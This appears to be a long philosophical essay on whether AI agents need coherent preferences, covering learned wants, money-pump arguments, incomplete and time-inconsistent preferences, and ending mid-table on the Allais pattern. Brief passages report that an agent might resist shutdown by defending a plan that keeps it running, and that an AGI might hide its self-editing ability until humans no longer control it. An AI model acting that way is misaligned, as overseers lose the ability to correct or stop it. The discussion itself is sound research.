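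Ustun and colleagues pooled several studies and found stronger effects on other behaviour. Infants turned their heads for longer towards the smell of a flavour they had encountered before birth (d = 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.91) and made mouthing movements for longer (d = 0.72, interval 0.31 to 1.14). For negative faces, the pooled effect was −0.87, but the interval ran from −2.39 to 0.66. The head-turning result rests on two studies of about 20 newborns each, one with garlic and one with anise, so its exact size is uncertain.

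Memories of smells from before birth may last for years. Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*, followed up children whose mothers had taken capsules of carrot or kale powder in the last weeks of pregnancy. At about three years old, the children made fewer crying faces when they smelled the vegetable their mothers had taken than when they smelled the other one. Only 12 of the original 34 children took part, so this result needs repeating.

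Experience seems to have less effect on the liking for sweetness. The Pennsylvania researchers tested 131 of the infants again at six months, and those whose parents had fed them sweetened water drank more of the sugar solution. But the parents chose what to feed them, and may have given more sugar to infants who already loved it. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* reports a systematic review in which seven of ten intervention studies found that early exposure to sweet tastes made no difference to later intake.

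Adults can also come to like things just by encountering them often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Zajonc had people read out invented "Turkish" words, some once and others up to 25 times, and then guess whether each word meant something good or bad. They guessed better meanings for the words they had read more often. Later experiments have mostly reproduced the effect, though liking can level off or fall after many repetitions.

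Mere exposure is the closest human parallel to a machine that learns wants without a reward. Participants in Zajonc's experiment gained nothing from the familiar words, and they could not have started with a preference for them because Zajonc had made the words up. A machine that ranked things higher when it met them often would end up with preferences that reflected its surroundings, like Sloman's robot in the chess club. We could describe its rule as a built-in preference for the familiar, but that preference would not specify carrots or chess.

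If people learn to prefer what they are exposed to, those who grow up in different cultures should want different things. Mennella and colleagues suggest that the flavours babies encounter before birth and in breast milk may help explain why cuisines differ.

Culture can also affect responses that seem more basic. One of the replies to Turner cites research from the 1960s that tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. The researchers suggested that growing up among buildings with square corners produces the illusion.

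The illusion is only indirect evidence about preferences, but it shows that a response can feel automatic to everyone in one society and still depend on where they grew up.

### What genes can specify

Turner argues that genes can't directly specify most of what adults want. Suppose evolution made people afraid of death through a brain circuit that produced fear whenever they thought about dying. The circuit would have to connect to the part of the brain that represents death. But a child forms the concept of death through experience, in neural connections that nobody could predict before she was born, so her genes can't contain instructions for attaching a circuit to it.

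Engineers have the same problem with neural networks. Before they train a network, they can't write a program to extract its estimate of how many trees there are, because they don't know how it will represent trees. Turner concludes that genes can't directly make people care about status, family or being cheated, since all of these involve learned concepts.

Turner argues that a given concept does not form in roughly the same place in every brain, because the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit connected to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others too. He acknowledges that this rules out only one way of finding a concept. He put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%.

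Genes can, however, specify responses to what the senses detect, because nerves from the eyes and tongue have predictable positions. Genes could encode a simple detector for cute faces that takes input from the eyes and triggers a reward, a signal that strengthens whatever the brain has just been doing. A child might then learn to care about her baby brother even though no gene refers to brothers.

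Some commenters argue that evolution can reach learned concepts in this way. One gives the example of imprinting. A newly hatched chick has a crude circuit that responds to any large thing moving nearby, which is usually its mother. While the chick follows her, it learns what she looks like, and eventually it follows only her. If the nearest large moving thing is a person or a glider, the chick becomes attached to that instead. The commenter sees similar mechanisms in sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy.

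Another reply is that animals regulated hunger and responded to danger long before they had a cortex, the part of the brain that learns complex models of the world. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. When someone thinks about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, the older systems produce bodily fear, so evolution may not have needed a separate way to find the concept of danger.

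Turner replied that imprinting starts from what the chick can see, so it doesn't show that genes can locate an abstract concept. He agreed that his post should have discussed the older systems, but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. Imprinting fits his account well, since a circuit that could recognise mothers as such wouldn't attach a chick to a glider.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, puts more emphasis on the innate circuits. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which builds up concepts and plans, and a Steering Subsystem, which evolution largely fixed. According to one commenter's summary, the Steering Subsystem can't interpret most of the concepts, but it responds to predictions of certain things it can detect, such as a taste or a smell. If a girl imagines walking to the bakery and this leads her brain to predict a sweet taste,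 the Steering Subsystem rewards the thought, which makes her more likely to go without requiring any innate representation of bakeries.

Turner's post opens by relating its argument to an earlier one by Byrnes about how hard it is to connect innate social instincts to learned concepts. Both writers think that adults have learned most of what they want, and that fairly simple innate circuits influence what people learn. They disagree mainly about how precisely those circuits can direct that learning, and some of the disagreement is over wording. If a handful of innate cues leads nearly every child to love her family, one person may say that genes specify the love, and another that they only make it likely.

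The size of the genome supports their shared view. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of the theory Turner helped develop, estimates that describing our innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. People have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, so it's very unlikely that genes list our wants one by one. But a short program can produce a long output, so the numbers alone don't show how much of the detail comes from experience.

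### Whether the comparison helps the argument

A child can learn to love carrots, so a preference for carrots doesn't have to be built in. But she was born liking sweetness and able to feel hunger and pain, so her case doesn't show that a learner can start with no preferences.

Inborn responses affect what a person later wants. If two infants learn equally well and have the same experiences, but one was born with the responses to sweet and bitter reversed, both will learn which fruits are sweet. One will seek those fruits and the other will avoid them, and neither will have made a mistake in reasoning.

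A defender might reply that a reward signal causes wants but is not itself a want. A boy may learn to love his grandmother partly because her company was rewarding, but he wants her company and not the reward, just as Sloman's kitten wants the leaf. If so, a machine could have a built-in reward signal without any built-in preference. But someone would still have to decide what triggered the signal, and that decision could affect the machine's wants as much as writing in a preference directly. The human case therefore gives much better support to the claim that the *content* of most preferences need not be built in than to the claim that nothing needs to be built in.

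People are also an odd model for a machine that begins with a preference for rationality, because infants want milk long before they show any interest in consistency. If Leibo and colleagues are right, people later learn even their standards of rationality from their culture.

Other kinds of learner may not need to start with appetites. Human infants may need them only because they would starve before they learned that food was good for them. A machine whose engineers supplied its electricity wouldn't face that danger, and mere exposure suggests one way it might acquire preferences without a reward. But people can't serve as an example of such a learner, because all humans start life with appetites.

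The defender can also point out that people don't simply obey their innate drives. Coffee drinkers learn to enjoy a bitter taste, vegetarians refuse meat that they find delicious, and hunger strikers refuse all food. A contributor to *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a discussion of whether AI should learn from human behaviour, says that we have preferences about our preferences, and calls this a key part of being a person. Perhaps innate drives are only a starting point, and we later judge them by standards that don't come from them.

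People's ability to override their drives shows that a built-in preference need not be permanent or determine what they finally do, but not that reason alone overrides it. A woman on hunger strike for better prison conditions cares about her fellow prisoners, and Hume would call that concern a contrary passion. It may itself have grown out of innate attachments. Another contributor to the same discussion argues that societies could hardly have taught people to cooperate without a biological basis for trust and altruism.

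The striker's hunger also doesn't go away when she decides not to eat, so she has to overrule it again each time a guard brings a meal. A machine that could edit its own code might delete such a drive permanently, as Bob deleted his craving for alcohol.

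## Whether cyclic preferences stop an agent from functioning

The hunger striker's wants conflict, but she can rank them, so she knows what to do when the guard brings a meal. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot rank the three, because whichever it has, it prefers another. If any inconsistency could undermine a reasoner, as the argument's fourth premise claims, we would expect this one to.

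Ordinary tastes can form a cycle. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), imagines someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth.

Counting criteria can also produce cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) shows that 99 criteria out of 100 can favour the second option over the first, 99 the third over the second, and so on up to the hundredth option, while 99 favour the first option over the hundredth. A machine that compared options two at a time could have such a cycle, unlike one that gave each option a single score and chose the highest.

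### A cent a swap

Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, and starts with A and ten dollars. A trader offers it each swap for one cent. The agent pays a cent to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now has A again but is three cents poorer. If it keeps trading this way, after 1,000 swaps it will have C and no money.

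Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes introduced this money pump in 1955. In their example, a job candidate, Mr S, keeps bribing a department head to exchange a prestigious post for a better-paid one and back again.

A money pump works only while the agent has trades to make. Usually someone has to offer them, but sometimes the agent's surroundings provide them. For example, a robot with cyclic preferences over three parking bays might run down its battery by driving from one to the next. But the coffee drinker has nothing left to trade after picking a cup and drinking it.

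The agent also has to be willing to pay for every swap. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some small price she would pay to get it. But to lose all ten dollars, she has to stay willing to pay as she gets poorer. If she valued her last five dollars more than any swap, she would stop halfway.

Finally, the agent has to consider each swap as if it were the only one. If it remembered its earlier swaps and refused to buy back anything it had given up, it would go from A to C to B and stop, having paid two cents. Even with a cycle of 100 options, it would pay at most 99 cents. A LessWrong question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asks why anyone should accept an argument against cyclic preferences that relies on such unrealistic assumptions, though it doesn't defend the preferences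 themselves.

### Pumps that survive foresight

An agent that can look ahead also escapes the simple pump. Suppose it knows that the trader will offer it C in exchange for A, then B for C, and finally A for B plus one cent, and that he will leave as soon as it refuses an offer. Accepting all three trades would leave the agent with A minus one cent, or A−. The agent prefers A− to B, and C to A−.

The agent can use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last offer to the first. If it had B at the last offer, it would accept A−, so accepting the second offer would lead to A−. It prefers C, which it would keep by refusing, so it would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to C, and the agent makes that one free swap and stops.

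By the 1990s many philosophers thought that this answered the money pump argument. Then Rabinowicz found that this answer fails against a persistent trader, who repeats a refused offer in the next of three rounds. In the last round, the agent will accept whatever he offers, because it prefers that to what it has and no more offers will follow. If it refuses once and then accepts twice, it will end up with B. If it accepts all three times, it will end up with A−, which it prefers to B. So it accepts all three times and pays for something it could have kept for free.

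This agent has to predict what it would do after refusing an offer it should have accepted. But if it had already made one irrational choice, it might have reason to expect another. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the offers. The agent starts with A, and this time the trader leaves as soon as the agent *accepts* an offer.

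| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay one cent to keep A | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: exchange A for B | B | C | Accept |
| Third: exchange A for C | C | A | Accept |

The reasoning in the table runs from the bottom up. The agent would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C. It would choose B, so the first offer is a choice between A− and B. The agent accepts A−, and so pays a cent to keep what it already had. Every choice the method recommends ends the trading, so the agent never has to trust itself to choose well after a mistake.

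Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a longer series in which the agent pays $1,000,000.02 at the first offer. In a version with 999 offers, our agent would lose $9.99 in a single trade. This works only if the agent knows the whole series in advance and one extra cent never changes its preference between neighbouring options, however much it has already agreed to pay.

The three-offer version exploits only agents that look ahead, so a trader would have to know how the agent reasons before relying on it. An agent with no foresight would refuse both A− and B, because it prefers A to each, and then exchange A for C without paying anything. The simple pump does exploit agents like this.

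An agent could escape both pumps by choosing a plan and sticking to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen calls resolute choice. It might decide at the start to end up with B, and do so even if it later preferred A−. Gustafsson rejects this in *Money-Pump Arguments* because he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options that are still open. Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful ability that rationality doesn't require. Whichever of them is right, a programmer could write a machine that kept to its plans, and it could have cyclic preferences without losing money to these traders.

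Rabinowicz also doubts that an agent must be irrational if someone can exploit it. Suppose a wife prefers a blue sofa to a red one and a red one to a green one, while her husband prefers green to blue. Neither has cyclic preferences. But if they share their money and decide separately, a trader can charge her to swap their red sofa for the blue one, charge him to swap the blue one for the green one, and then charge her to swap the green one for the red one. The couple loses money because they don't coordinate, and an agent's choices at different times may be uncoordinated in the same way.

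One could reply that the couple are two people, whereas a single agent ought to be able to coordinate with itself. But that reply is about whether the agent is rational, while the fourth premise is about whether it can operate. An agent that has lost ten dollars can still reason. It will stop working only if it needs the money for something essential, such as electricity, and keeps meeting traders who know how to exploit it.

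### Choosing from a cycle

A cycle might stop an agent from choosing even if nobody exploits it. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has to pick one of them. If it may choose an option only when it prefers no other available option to that one, it can't choose any of the three.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recommends utility functions for AI systems partly because, he says, preferences that aren't complete and transitive don't support the choice of a most preferred outcome. That is true when an agent chooses from within a cycle, but if it preferred an option outside it to every option in the cycle, it could choose that one. An agent can also choose without having a most preferred outcome, as long as it follows a different rule.

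Rabinowicz points out that when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each preference may reflect only what the agent would consider worth choosing if those two were the only options. When all three are available, it might consider all of them worth choosing. He calls a cycle benign if the agent still considers something in it worth choosing, and vicious if it doesn't. For example, a committee that found three candidates in a cycle might reasonably treat them as tied.

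*Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule that makes this more precise. It excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that the option beats. Suppose the choice is between A, A−, B and C. The rule excludes A−, because the agent prefers A both to A− and to B, the only option that A− beats. A, B and C remain.

This rule stops the agent from choosing A− when A is also available, but it doesn't protect the agent from every pump. In the simple pump, the agent may decide to make two free swaps and end up with B. Once it has B, it can only keep B or switch to A−. Because A is no longer available, the rule allows the switch, and the agent pays for it.

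The agent also needs a way to pick from the options that remain. It could choose at random, which costs nothing if it chooses only once. But if it chose again every minute and paid a cent each time the result changed, it would switch about two-thirds of the time and lose about $6.67 over 1,000 choices.

The agent could instead keep whatever it already has. It then loses nothing by switching, but what it ends up with depends on what it started with, and it will pass up things it prefers. If it refused to exchange A for C even when those were the only options, it would no longer be disposed to choose C over A, so it would no longer prefer C to A. An agent avoids this problem if it keeps what it has only when all the options in the cycle are available.

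### Piper's contradiction

Adrian Piper argues in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014) that Mr S's choices would be irrational even if nobody took his bribes, because they are inconsistent. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, her Kantian account of the self, she argues that standard decision theory can't express what makes the choices inconsistent.

"Rex prefers vegetables to beans" and "Rex prefers beans to vegetables" don't contradict each other in ordinary logic, because neither statement is the negation of the other. Decision theorists add axioms to exclude the combination, but this removes cyclic choosers only from the theory. Actual people still make cyclic choices, whereas a real contradiction, such as its both raining and not raining at the same place and time, never occurs.

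Piper's solution is to change how we write preferences. On her analysis, someone who prefers vegetables to rice prefers "vegetables and not rice". Suppose that Rex, a character in her examples, has these preferences:

1. He prefers vegetables to rice.
2. He prefers rice to beans.
3. He prefers beans to vegetables.

By transitivity, the second and third preferences imply that he prefers rice to vegetables. This and the first preference imply that he prefers vegetables to vegetables. In Piper's notation, he prefers "vegetables and not vegetables", which is a contradiction.

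*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that transitivity applies to Rex because it is part of what it means to have a genuine preference. To rank three options, someone has to apply the idea of one thing ranking above another consistently over time, and remember how the two options in front of them relate to the third. Rex has forgotten his first two comparisons by the time he makes the last one, so the book concludes that he hasn't ranked the options at all.

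On Piper's account, we can recognise something only by applying concepts to it, and those concepts must be consistent with one another and fit under more general ones. Everything in a person's perspective, including her preferences, must fit together in this way. If her choices depended entirely on the moment and had no connection with her earlier ones, she wouldn't be a single agent acting intentionally.

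Piper's derivation is valid, but it takes transitivity as a premise. Rabinowicz gives much the same derivation in a footnote but concludes that cyclic preferences can't be transitive. If they were, he says, an agent with a cycle would prefer each option to itself, which the meaning of "prefer" rules out. Piper concludes instead that cyclic preferences aren't genuine preferences. The two disagree about what counts as a preference, so logic can't settle which of them is right.

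Piper knows that transitivity needs a defence. When the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff suggested a similar derivation in the usual notation, she objected that it didn't state the conditions under which preferences are transitive. Her own argument therefore depends on her claim that anyone with a stable concept of ranking and a good memory will have transitive preferences.

That claim seems to be false. The coffee drinker could write her three preferences on a card, read them together and still have all of them. A program could store "A over B, B over C, C over A" in a table and apply it perfectly for years. In her 2014 paper, Piper argues that cycles require several choices over time, because a single choice from three options reveals only one favourite. But here she assumes that choices reveal preferences, a theory she attributes to Davidson and his colleagues and rejects elsewhere. If preferences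 are dispositions to choose, the program has all three before it makes any choice.

Another of Piper's characters, Gertrude, prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla for its sweetness, vanilla to coffee for its taste, and coffee to chocolate for its texture. Piper thinks that Gertrude contradicts herself and should decide how much each quality matters relative to the others. The advice is sensible, and following it would give her a ranking. But she would contradict herself only if she affirmed and denied the same thing in the same respect, and she puts chocolate ahead for its sweetness and behind for its texture. She could also think that the three qualities matter equally without violating any law of logic.

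Piper is more plausible about memory. An agent that forgot every comparison as soon as it made it, and whose preferences changed from moment to moment, could hardly carry out a plan. But Gertrude can hold down a job and bring up children while her preferences among ice creams are cyclic. Like Davidson's argument about interpretation, Piper's account gives us reason to think an agent can't be inconsistent about everything, but not that a single cycle will stop it from functioning.

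### Does one contradiction justify everything?

A single contradiction might still do serious damage if it spread to an agent's other judgments. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. Suppose a reasoner accepts both P and not-P. From P, it can infer "P or Q" for any Q. From "P or Q" and not-P, it can then infer Q. If evaluations worked the same way, an agent with one cycle could conclude that anything was better than anything else.

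This could happen to a machine that stored its evaluations as sentences and accepted everything that followed from them by classical logic:

1. It has stored "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A".
2. It accepts that "better than" is transitive, so it infers that A is better than C.
3. It accepts that two things can't each be better than the other, so it infers that C is not better than A.
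4. From "C is better than A", it infers that either C is better than A or a paperclip is better than a patient's recovery.
5. From steps 3 and 4, it infers that a paperclip is better than a patient's recovery.

It could prove the opposite just as easily, so its conclusions would be no use for deciding what to do.

But the three stored sentences don't contradict one another until the machine adds the principles in steps 2 and 3. A machine that only looked up which of two options it preferred would never derive the contradiction. Preferring something is also different from believing a sentence that says it is better. If a woman wants to move to Paris and also wants to stay in London, it doesn't follow that she wants to move to Mars.

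Piper makes a related distinction between having two contradictory intentions and having one intention with a contradictory object. A man may intend to go to the shop and also intend not to go. It doesn't follow that he has a single intention to both go and not go, which would be an intention to do something impossible.

Piper's notation needs this distinction even when an agent's preferences are consistent. Suppose Bertram prefers vegetables to rice and rice to beans. Piper writes these preferences as "vegetables and not rice" and "rice and not beans". Combining their contents would give the contradiction "rice and not rice", even though there is nothing wrong with his ranking. Her No-Trespass Rule therefore forbids logical inferences that combine the contents of separate preferences. A reasoner that followed the rule could have two conflicting preferences without drawing arbitrary conclusions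 from them.

A reasoner could also use a weaker logic. Paraconsistent logics are designed to prevent explosion, many of them by rejecting the inference from "P or Q" and "not-P" to Q. Argumentation frameworks are another option, because two arguments that attack each other, like those about the dam, don't support any unrelated conclusion.

With these methods, the reasoner gives up inferences that are usually helpful. A machine that can rely on transitivity can store its preferences among 100 options as a single ranked list and work out any comparison from it. Without transitivity, it may need to store all 4,950 comparisons separately. But a machine with one cycle among three options can still rely on transitivity elsewhere. It can put the three in one place on the list, rank everything else above or below them, and store three extra comparisons for choices within the group.

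## Departures from the axioms that may be stable

Cyclic preferences are hard to defend, but other departures from the axioms seem more reasonable. A student may be unable to rank two careers, and a gambler may give certainty more weight than expected utility theory allows. If such preferences can last in an agent that works well, or in one that could remove them, the argument's fourth premise is too strong.

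### Incomplete preferences

Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life. Suppose a woman can't rank a week in Rome against a week of hiking in Norway. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to one would decide it, just as a dollar off would decide between two equally good theatre seats. But when the hotel in Rome adds a free breakfast, she still can't rank the two holidays. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

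Suppose a traveler prefers Rome with breakfast (A+) to Rome without breakfast (A), but ranks neither against Norway (B). No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give B the same utility as both A and A+. A and A+ would then have equal utility, although she prefers A+.

An agent can have a gap in her preferences between A and B even if she has to choose one. If she picks at random between A and B, and also between A+ and B, but always takes A+ over A, her behaviour shows the gap.

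The standard objection is a money pump. She starts with A+, and a travel company offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer either, so she may accept. The company then offers to swap B for A, and she may accept that too, which leaves her with Rome but without the breakfast she started with.

In the pump for cyclic preferences, the agent preferred every trade it made. Here the woman can make each trade without going against her preferences, but she doesn't prefer to make any of them. She can therefore protect herself by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up A+, she refuses A and goes to Norway. Refusing is consistent with her preferences because she never preferred A to B.

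The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proposed this rule, argues that it never forces an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

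An agent can also lose by being too cautious. Suppose the woman starts with A, and the company will offer her B for A and then A+ for B. If she swaps only for things she prefers, she refuses B and never gets the breakfast. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley gives a broader rule that covers both cases. Thornley models the agent as having several utility functions, perhaps one that favours cities and one that favours mountains. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. So the woman would not keep A, but she could stop at B or go on to A+.

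### Whether a theorem forces completeness

Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists.

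The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent. It doesn't show that anything bad happens to an agent with other preferences, and neither does Savage's theorem. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

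The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley's rule contradicts one of those assumptions. He also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences may avoid those too. This removes a supposed proof that a capable machine can't have such gaps, but it doesn't make them likely.

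Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, went further and proved that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies. (He is not the Steve Petersen who argued that coherence leads to ethics.) His agents have to satisfy a condition called Suzumura consistency. Under this condition, if an agent finds A at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and so on along a chain that leads back to A, none of these comparisons may be a strict preference. The woman choosing a holiday satisfies it, and an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires this condition but not completeness.

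Bradley also proposed a rule for choosing, in which the agent first discards every option that it likes less than some other option, and then any option it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Sami Petersen adapted the rule to plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, his agent may pick any that it didn't previously consider worse than another of them. He proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if it is uncertain what will happen. The result holds for agents that reason backwards from the last choice. It also holds for agents that make a fresh plan at each step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.

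An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore function well. It is harder to say whether its preferences will stay incomplete.

### Whether the gaps survive planning

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to close them. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

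| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could do better by agreeing in advance that John will sometimes allow the first trade and David will sometimes allow the second.

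Suppose that without a deal they would have mushroom at 30 dinners out of 100, anchovy at 40 and pepperoni at 30. The deal moves ten dinners from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. They now have mushroom at 20 dinners, anchovy at 40 and pepperoni at 40, and each of them gains 10 points. If they drop their vetoes on these trades entirely, they will act on a single ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Wentworth and Lorell suggest setting the odds by a random draw, so that the amount of anchovy stays the same on average.

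Thornley replied that the friends lose out only because they consider one trade at a time. If they could see that pepperoni would follow anchovy, his broader rule would already keep them from staying with mushroom. If they couldn't see it, they wouldn't know what they had missed and would have no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell had noticed this difficulty, and they suggest that a designer or a training process might look ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent and complete its preferences for it.

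Even then, completing the preferences helps only if some opportunities are more common than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A over B with probability p. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, so choosing A was a mistake. The other half, choosing A would have led to an offer of an improved version of B, so choosing B was a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first situation arises 60% of the time, a designer can reduce the chance of a mistake to 40% by making the agent always choose B.

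The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen raises a different problem, that an agent using Sami Petersen's rule may act exactly like one with complete preferences. The holidays show how this could happen. Suppose the woman will learn tomorrow whether Rome includes breakfast, which has a 50% chance, and will then choose between Rome and Norway. She has four possible plans:

| If Rome includes breakfast | If it doesn't | Complete ranking that would lead to this plan |
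|---|---|---|
| Rome | Rome | A+, A, B |
| Norway | Norway | B, A+, A |
| Rome | Norway | A+, B, A |
| Norway | Rome | None |

The third and fourth plans both give her a 50% chance of Norway, but otherwise the third gives her Rome with breakfast and the fourth gives her Rome without it. If she cares only about her chances of each holiday, she should reject the fourth plan because the third is better. Each of the other plans is one that somebody with a complete ranking would follow. Deciding by coin flip tomorrow is also worse than the third plan, because it has the same chance of Norway but might leave her in Rome without breakfast.

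Sami Petersen answers that an agent can follow a plan without preferring its outcome to the alternatives. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. He also proves that some gaps in an agent's preferences remain when it faces options it didn't foresee. Suppose it can rank fruits and rank books, but can't rank any fruit against any book. If no chance events are involved, its choice between the best fruit and the best book will remain arbitrary however many choices it has already made.

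A comment on Thornley's article objects that the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start, because it picks a plan and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. The objection matters most for Thornley's own purpose, since he hopes to build machines that don't resist being switched off. He would do this by giving them a preferential gap between any future in which they run for a short time and any in which they run for a long time. If a machine arbitrarily picked a plan that kept it running and then defended that plan, it would still resist being switched off, even though it could have picked another plan.

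Whether the woman's preferences remain incomplete therefore depends on what we count as incomplete. If two copies of her planned separately, one might go to Rome and the other to Norway, which wouldn't happen if they shared a complete ranking. But someone who watched only one copy would see no gap in her preferences.

An agent with a preferential gap also has little reason to resist deliberate changes that would close it. Someone who prefers Rome has a reason not to become a person who prefers Norway, because she would then choose what she now considers the worse holiday. Someone with a gap between the two has no such reason, since she considers neither holiday worse. In the discussion with Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley calls this a serious limitation. As one remedy, he considers training machines to want to keep their current pattern of preferences. Without such a want, an agent can function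 with incomplete preferences and keep them after reflection, but it wouldn't mind losing them.

### Preferences that change with time

An agent can satisfy every axiom at each moment and still disagree with itself from one day to the next. Suppose it values a sum of money at the amount divided by (1 + the number of days until it arrives). It prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow, because $10 is worth 10 to it and $15 tomorrow is worth 7.5. But it also prefers $15 in 31 days to $10 in 30 days. As day 30 approaches, it changes its mind:

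| Day on which it compares them | Value of $10 on day 30 | Value of $15 on day 31 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.47 | Wait for $15 |
| 28 | 3.33 | 3.75 | Wait for $15 |
| 29 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 30 | 10 | 7.5 | Take $10 |

Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Their standard model avoids the reversal by multiplying the value of a reward by the same fraction for every day of delay. If that fraction is 0.9, $15 a day later is always worth 1.35 times as much as $10, whether the $10 is due now or in a month. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, note that Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard model in 1937, called its assumptions arbitrary. Almost every other way of discounting makes an agent inconsistent over time. They conclude that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities, would almost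 certainly be inconsistent over time if its utility function emerged unpredictably from its code.

A trader can exploit such an agent if it doesn't foresee its change of mind. On day 0, it will pay 10 cents to exchange $10 on day 30 for $15 on day 31. On day 30, it will pay $2 to reverse the exchange. It ends up with $7.90 instead of $10. An agent that foresaw the reversal wouldn't pay for the first exchange unless it could prevent itself from reversing it.

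Miller and Yampolskiy consider how an AGI might influence the choices of its later selves, which it would regard as something like other agents. It could make a choice in advance and leave its later self no way to change it. It could also make its later self less intelligent, or corrupt the information that self received. The later self would then know that its predecessor had been better placed to decide, and might follow the earlier plan to avoid a worse mistake. This would be dangerous if the later self met a situation that the plan didn't cover.

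The AGI could instead edit its utility function to divide each reward by 1 + t + m, where t is the number of days until the reward arrives and m is the number of days since the edit. If it made the edit on day 0, then on day 30 it would value $10 now at 10/31 and $15 tomorrow at 15/32, so it would wait for the $15, as it had planned.

The edit removes the reversals but keeps the original agent's special concern for day 0. The agent valued a dollar tomorrow at half a dollar today before the edit, and values it at 31/32 of a dollar a month after. It has become far more patient because the agent on day 0, though impatient, didn't care much which of two distant days the money came on.

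Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent can't approve of its future change of mind. If it already wanted its future self to take the $10, its present preferences would favour the $10. But the agent may disapprove of the change and still not prevent it. Its designers may have stopped it from editing its utility function. It might also hide its ability to edit itself until humans no longer control it, or put off the edit because it has something more urgent to do.

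An agent with time-inconsistent preferences can still function, especially if it foresees its own changes of mind, but those preferences aren't reflectively stable if the agent can easily prevent the changes. They are unstable because the agent's earlier preferences conflict with its later ones. An agent that never looked ahead wouldn't foresee this conflict, so it could keep reversing its plans indefinitely.

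### The Allais pattern

The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people find reasonable but that breaks independence, the axiom about mixing the same third outcome into two options. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each gamble pays as follows:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
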